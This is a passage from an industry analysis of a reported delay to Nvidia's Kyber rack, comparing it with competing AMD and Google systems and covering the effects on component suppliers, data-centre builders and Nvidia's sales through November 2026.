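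AMD (2026) advertises up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Nvidia's Rubin rack. AMD based this figure on its performance estimates for one model and its projections of hourly rental prices, so customers will want to run their own tests.

AMD's MI500 generation is due in 2027, in a rack called Helios 500, and ServeTheHome expects it late in the year. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, predicted that it would give the company the lead in scale-up computing, according to Fierce Network's *AMD launches full-stack AI compute for agentic era*.

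AMD did not give a domain size for Helios 500 in its July announcement. The most specific figure is from 2025, when Tom's Hardware cited SemiAnalysis as describing a 256-GPU system built around the MI500. That would be more than three times as large as Oberon's domain and nearly twice as large as Kyber's. AMD may have changed its plans since then.

With a system that large, AMD would face some of the same problems as Nvidia. Patel and colleagues think copper can't connect many more than 144 GPUs in one rack, so AMD would need longer copper links between racks, a network with more stages, or optics. Mujtaba expects the MI500 to rely heavily on co-packaged optics, which SemiAnalysis doesn't expect to be widely used in scale-up networks until 2029. If both are right, AMD could miss its own date for the same reason that Nvidia's optical NVL576 is unlikely to ship in volume.

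Even if AMD ships on schedule, its lead might be short. Tom's Hardware expected AMD's 256-GPU system in late 2027, with production increasing in 2028. SemiAnalysis now expects Kyber in 2028 as well. AMD could have the larger system first, but many customers would be able to order both within months of each other.

AMD's record with the current generation is encouraging. Tom's Hardware reported that AMD had denied an earlier claim that Helios would be late, and The Next Web put the start of mass production in the second quarter of 2027. In November 2026, Su told analysts that AMD had shipped the MI455X in volume during the third quarter. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle already had their first Helios racks running, according to *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand* (Kovar, 2026).

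AMD is still much smaller, though. Its data centre revenue that quarter was $8.5 billion, including ordinary server processors. Nvidia took in $20 billion from Vera Rubin alone in the platform's first quarter. AMD might not be able to supply enough racks to a customer that turned away from Nvidia because of Kyber.

### Google's much larger pods

The other product SemiAnalysis named was Google's "TPUv8i Broadfly". TPUs (tensor processing units) are AI chips that Google designs, and the TPU 8i is its version for running models. Google's *Our eighth generation TPUs* calls the network layout "Boardfly", so "Broadfly" appears to be a mistake.

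StorageReview reports that Google's TPU 8i has a scale-up domain of 1,152 chips, each with 288 gigabytes of memory. The total of 332 terabytes is more than twice what the original Kyber plan offered and at least nine times as much as a Rubin Ultra Oberon rack. Google's training chip, the TPU 8t, comes in pods of 9,600 chips.

These numbers aren't directly comparable with Nvidia's. In an Oberon or Kyber rack, data passes through one switch chip to get from any GPU to any other. Google arranges its 1,152 chips in 36 groups of 32 and links every group to every other. No chip can link directly to all the others, so some data presumably has to make several hops, which could slow exchanges that involve the whole pod. But Google can keep a very large model inside one domain, which Nvidia couldn't match in 2027 without Kyber or optical links.

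The racks customers can buy have 72 of Nvidia's current GPUs. Tom's Hardware gives a maximum of 576 in a single NVLink deployment, which would narrow the gap considerably, but Nvidia has only an internal prototype of that size.

| System | Chips in one domain | Memory | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin, Oberon | 72 | 21 TB | Shipping |
| Nvidia two-die Rubin Ultra, Oberon | 72 | 28–37 TB | Second half of 2027 |
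| Nvidia two-die Rubin Ultra, Kyber | 144 | 55–74 TB | 2028, according to SemiAnalysis |
| AMD Helios | 72 | 31 TB | Shipping |
| AMD MI500 system | 256 (2025 report) | Not announced | Late 2027, more in 2028 |
| Google TPU 8i | 1,152 | 332 TB | Late 2027, according to NAND Research |

The TPU 8i's release date is uncertain. NAND Research expects general availability in late 2027, about the same time as Rubin Ultra. If that is right, Google's cloud customers would get little or no head start, although Google might use the chips for its own models sooner.

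Switching to TPUs also takes work, because software tuned for Nvidia's GPUs needs changes before it runs well on them. A company that wants its own racks can't simply replace an Nvidia order with time on Google's cloud. Google also offers Vera Rubin NVL72 to cloud customers, which Tom's Hardware takes as a sign that Google doesn't intend TPUs as a direct replacement for Nvidia's chips.

Google's pods would be eight times as large as a Kyber domain even if Nvidia shipped the rack on time. A delay would therefore mainly help Google with customers who need more than 72 GPUs in one domain but no more than 144.

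### Falling shares and half-planned halls

Investors sold shares in companies that supply circuit boards and their materials on July 6, the first trading day after the SemiAnalysis thread. Quartz lists the largest falls:

| Company | Country or territory | Fall on July 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Kingboard Laminates | Hong Kong | 18% |
| Samsung Electro-Mechanics | South Korea | 11% |
| Ibiden | Japan | Up to 10% |
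| Elite Material | Taiwan | 10% |

Before their shares fell, Kingboard Laminates was up more than 470% for the year and Samsung Electro-Mechanics more than 600%. Afterward, they were still up more than 360% and 520%. Gary Tan of the investment firm Allspring said a Kyber delay didn't necessarily mean lower spending on AI, according to The Decoder. Shawn Oh of the South Korean brokerage NH Investment & Securities saw more uncertainty about Nvidia's plans and more room for competing systems.

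Nvidia's own shares barely moved. They were down less than 0.1% before the market opened and finished the day 0.37% higher. Nvidia said its roadmap was intact, but Tom's Hardware published that statement at 4:10 p.m. Pacific time, three hours after the market had closed. Unless investors had already heard it elsewhere, they had decided without it that the news wasn't very damaging.

The difference between Nvidia and its suppliers makes sense because Nvidia can sell two Oberon racks in place of one Kyber, while a company that hoped to supply the midplane loses that order for at least a year. Jefferies expected the substitution to help cable makers. Coinlive reported that SemiAnalysis had warned in June of schedule pressure on suppliers of power systems, switches and optical modules for Rubin Ultra and Kyber.

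Data centre builders have a harder problem because they make decisions long before the racks arrive. Data Center Frontier's *AMD Helios Takes AI Infrastructure Fight to Rack Scale* notes that choosing an AI system also means choosing the cooling, rack dimensions and electrical distribution. A builder who planned a hall for Kyber would have allowed for several hundred kilowatts per rack and separate cabinets for the 800-volt power equipment.

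Suppose a hall was meant to hold 100 Kyber racks. With one power rack for every one or two Kyber racks, it would have 150 to 200 cabinet positions. If the builder allowed 450 kilowatts per Kyber rack, a reasonable estimate for the two-die chip, the total would be 45 megawatts. Two hundred Oberon racks at today's 225 kilowatts would use the same power and provide the same number of GPUs, but they would fit only if the hall had the full 200 positions.

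A builder who planned for 100 racks of the four-die chip, at about 660 kilowatts each, would have 66 megawatts. Filling every position with Oberon racks would use only 34 to 45 megawatts, leaving about a third to a half of the power unused. The builder could add racks if there was floor space elsewhere, but those racks would need extra pipes and network cables.

The electrical equipment should be less of an obstacle, because Rubin racks can run on alternating current or 800-volt direct current. But the money already spent on power racks would bring little benefit until Kyber arrived.

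### Nvidia's sales through November 2026

The reported Kyber delay has not visibly hurt Nvidia so far. The company reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on October 25, up 20% from the previous quarter, including $107.6 billion from data centres. The results were better than analysts had expected (Wheatley, 2026, *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*). Gross margin was 74.9%, almost unchanged from the previous quarter, so there is no sign that Nvidia had to offer large discounts to keep customers.

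These results mainly show that customers kept buying Oberon racks after the July report. If many of them had decided to wait for a better system or move to a rival, Rubin orders would probably have fallen first. The results provide little information about Kyber itself, because Nvidia didn't plan to sell any Kyber racks until the second half of 2027.

EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026) reports that Nvidia expects $130 billion in sales in the current quarter, excluding data centre processors sold to China. Shilov reports that its commitments to suppliers and customers have risen to $540 billion. Nvidia is preparing to deliver a lot of hardware in 2027, but it hasn't disclosed how much of its forecast growth for fiscal 2028 depends on Kyber.

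Even without a delay, Kyber would normally contribute little to Nvidia's sales in the financial year ending in January 2028. New racks usually sell in limited numbers at first, and the original schedule allowed at most two quarters of Kyber sales before the year ended. A delay could therefore cost Nvidia more in the following year, when large customers would otherwise have been buying Kyber in volume and AMD's 256-GPU system might also be available.
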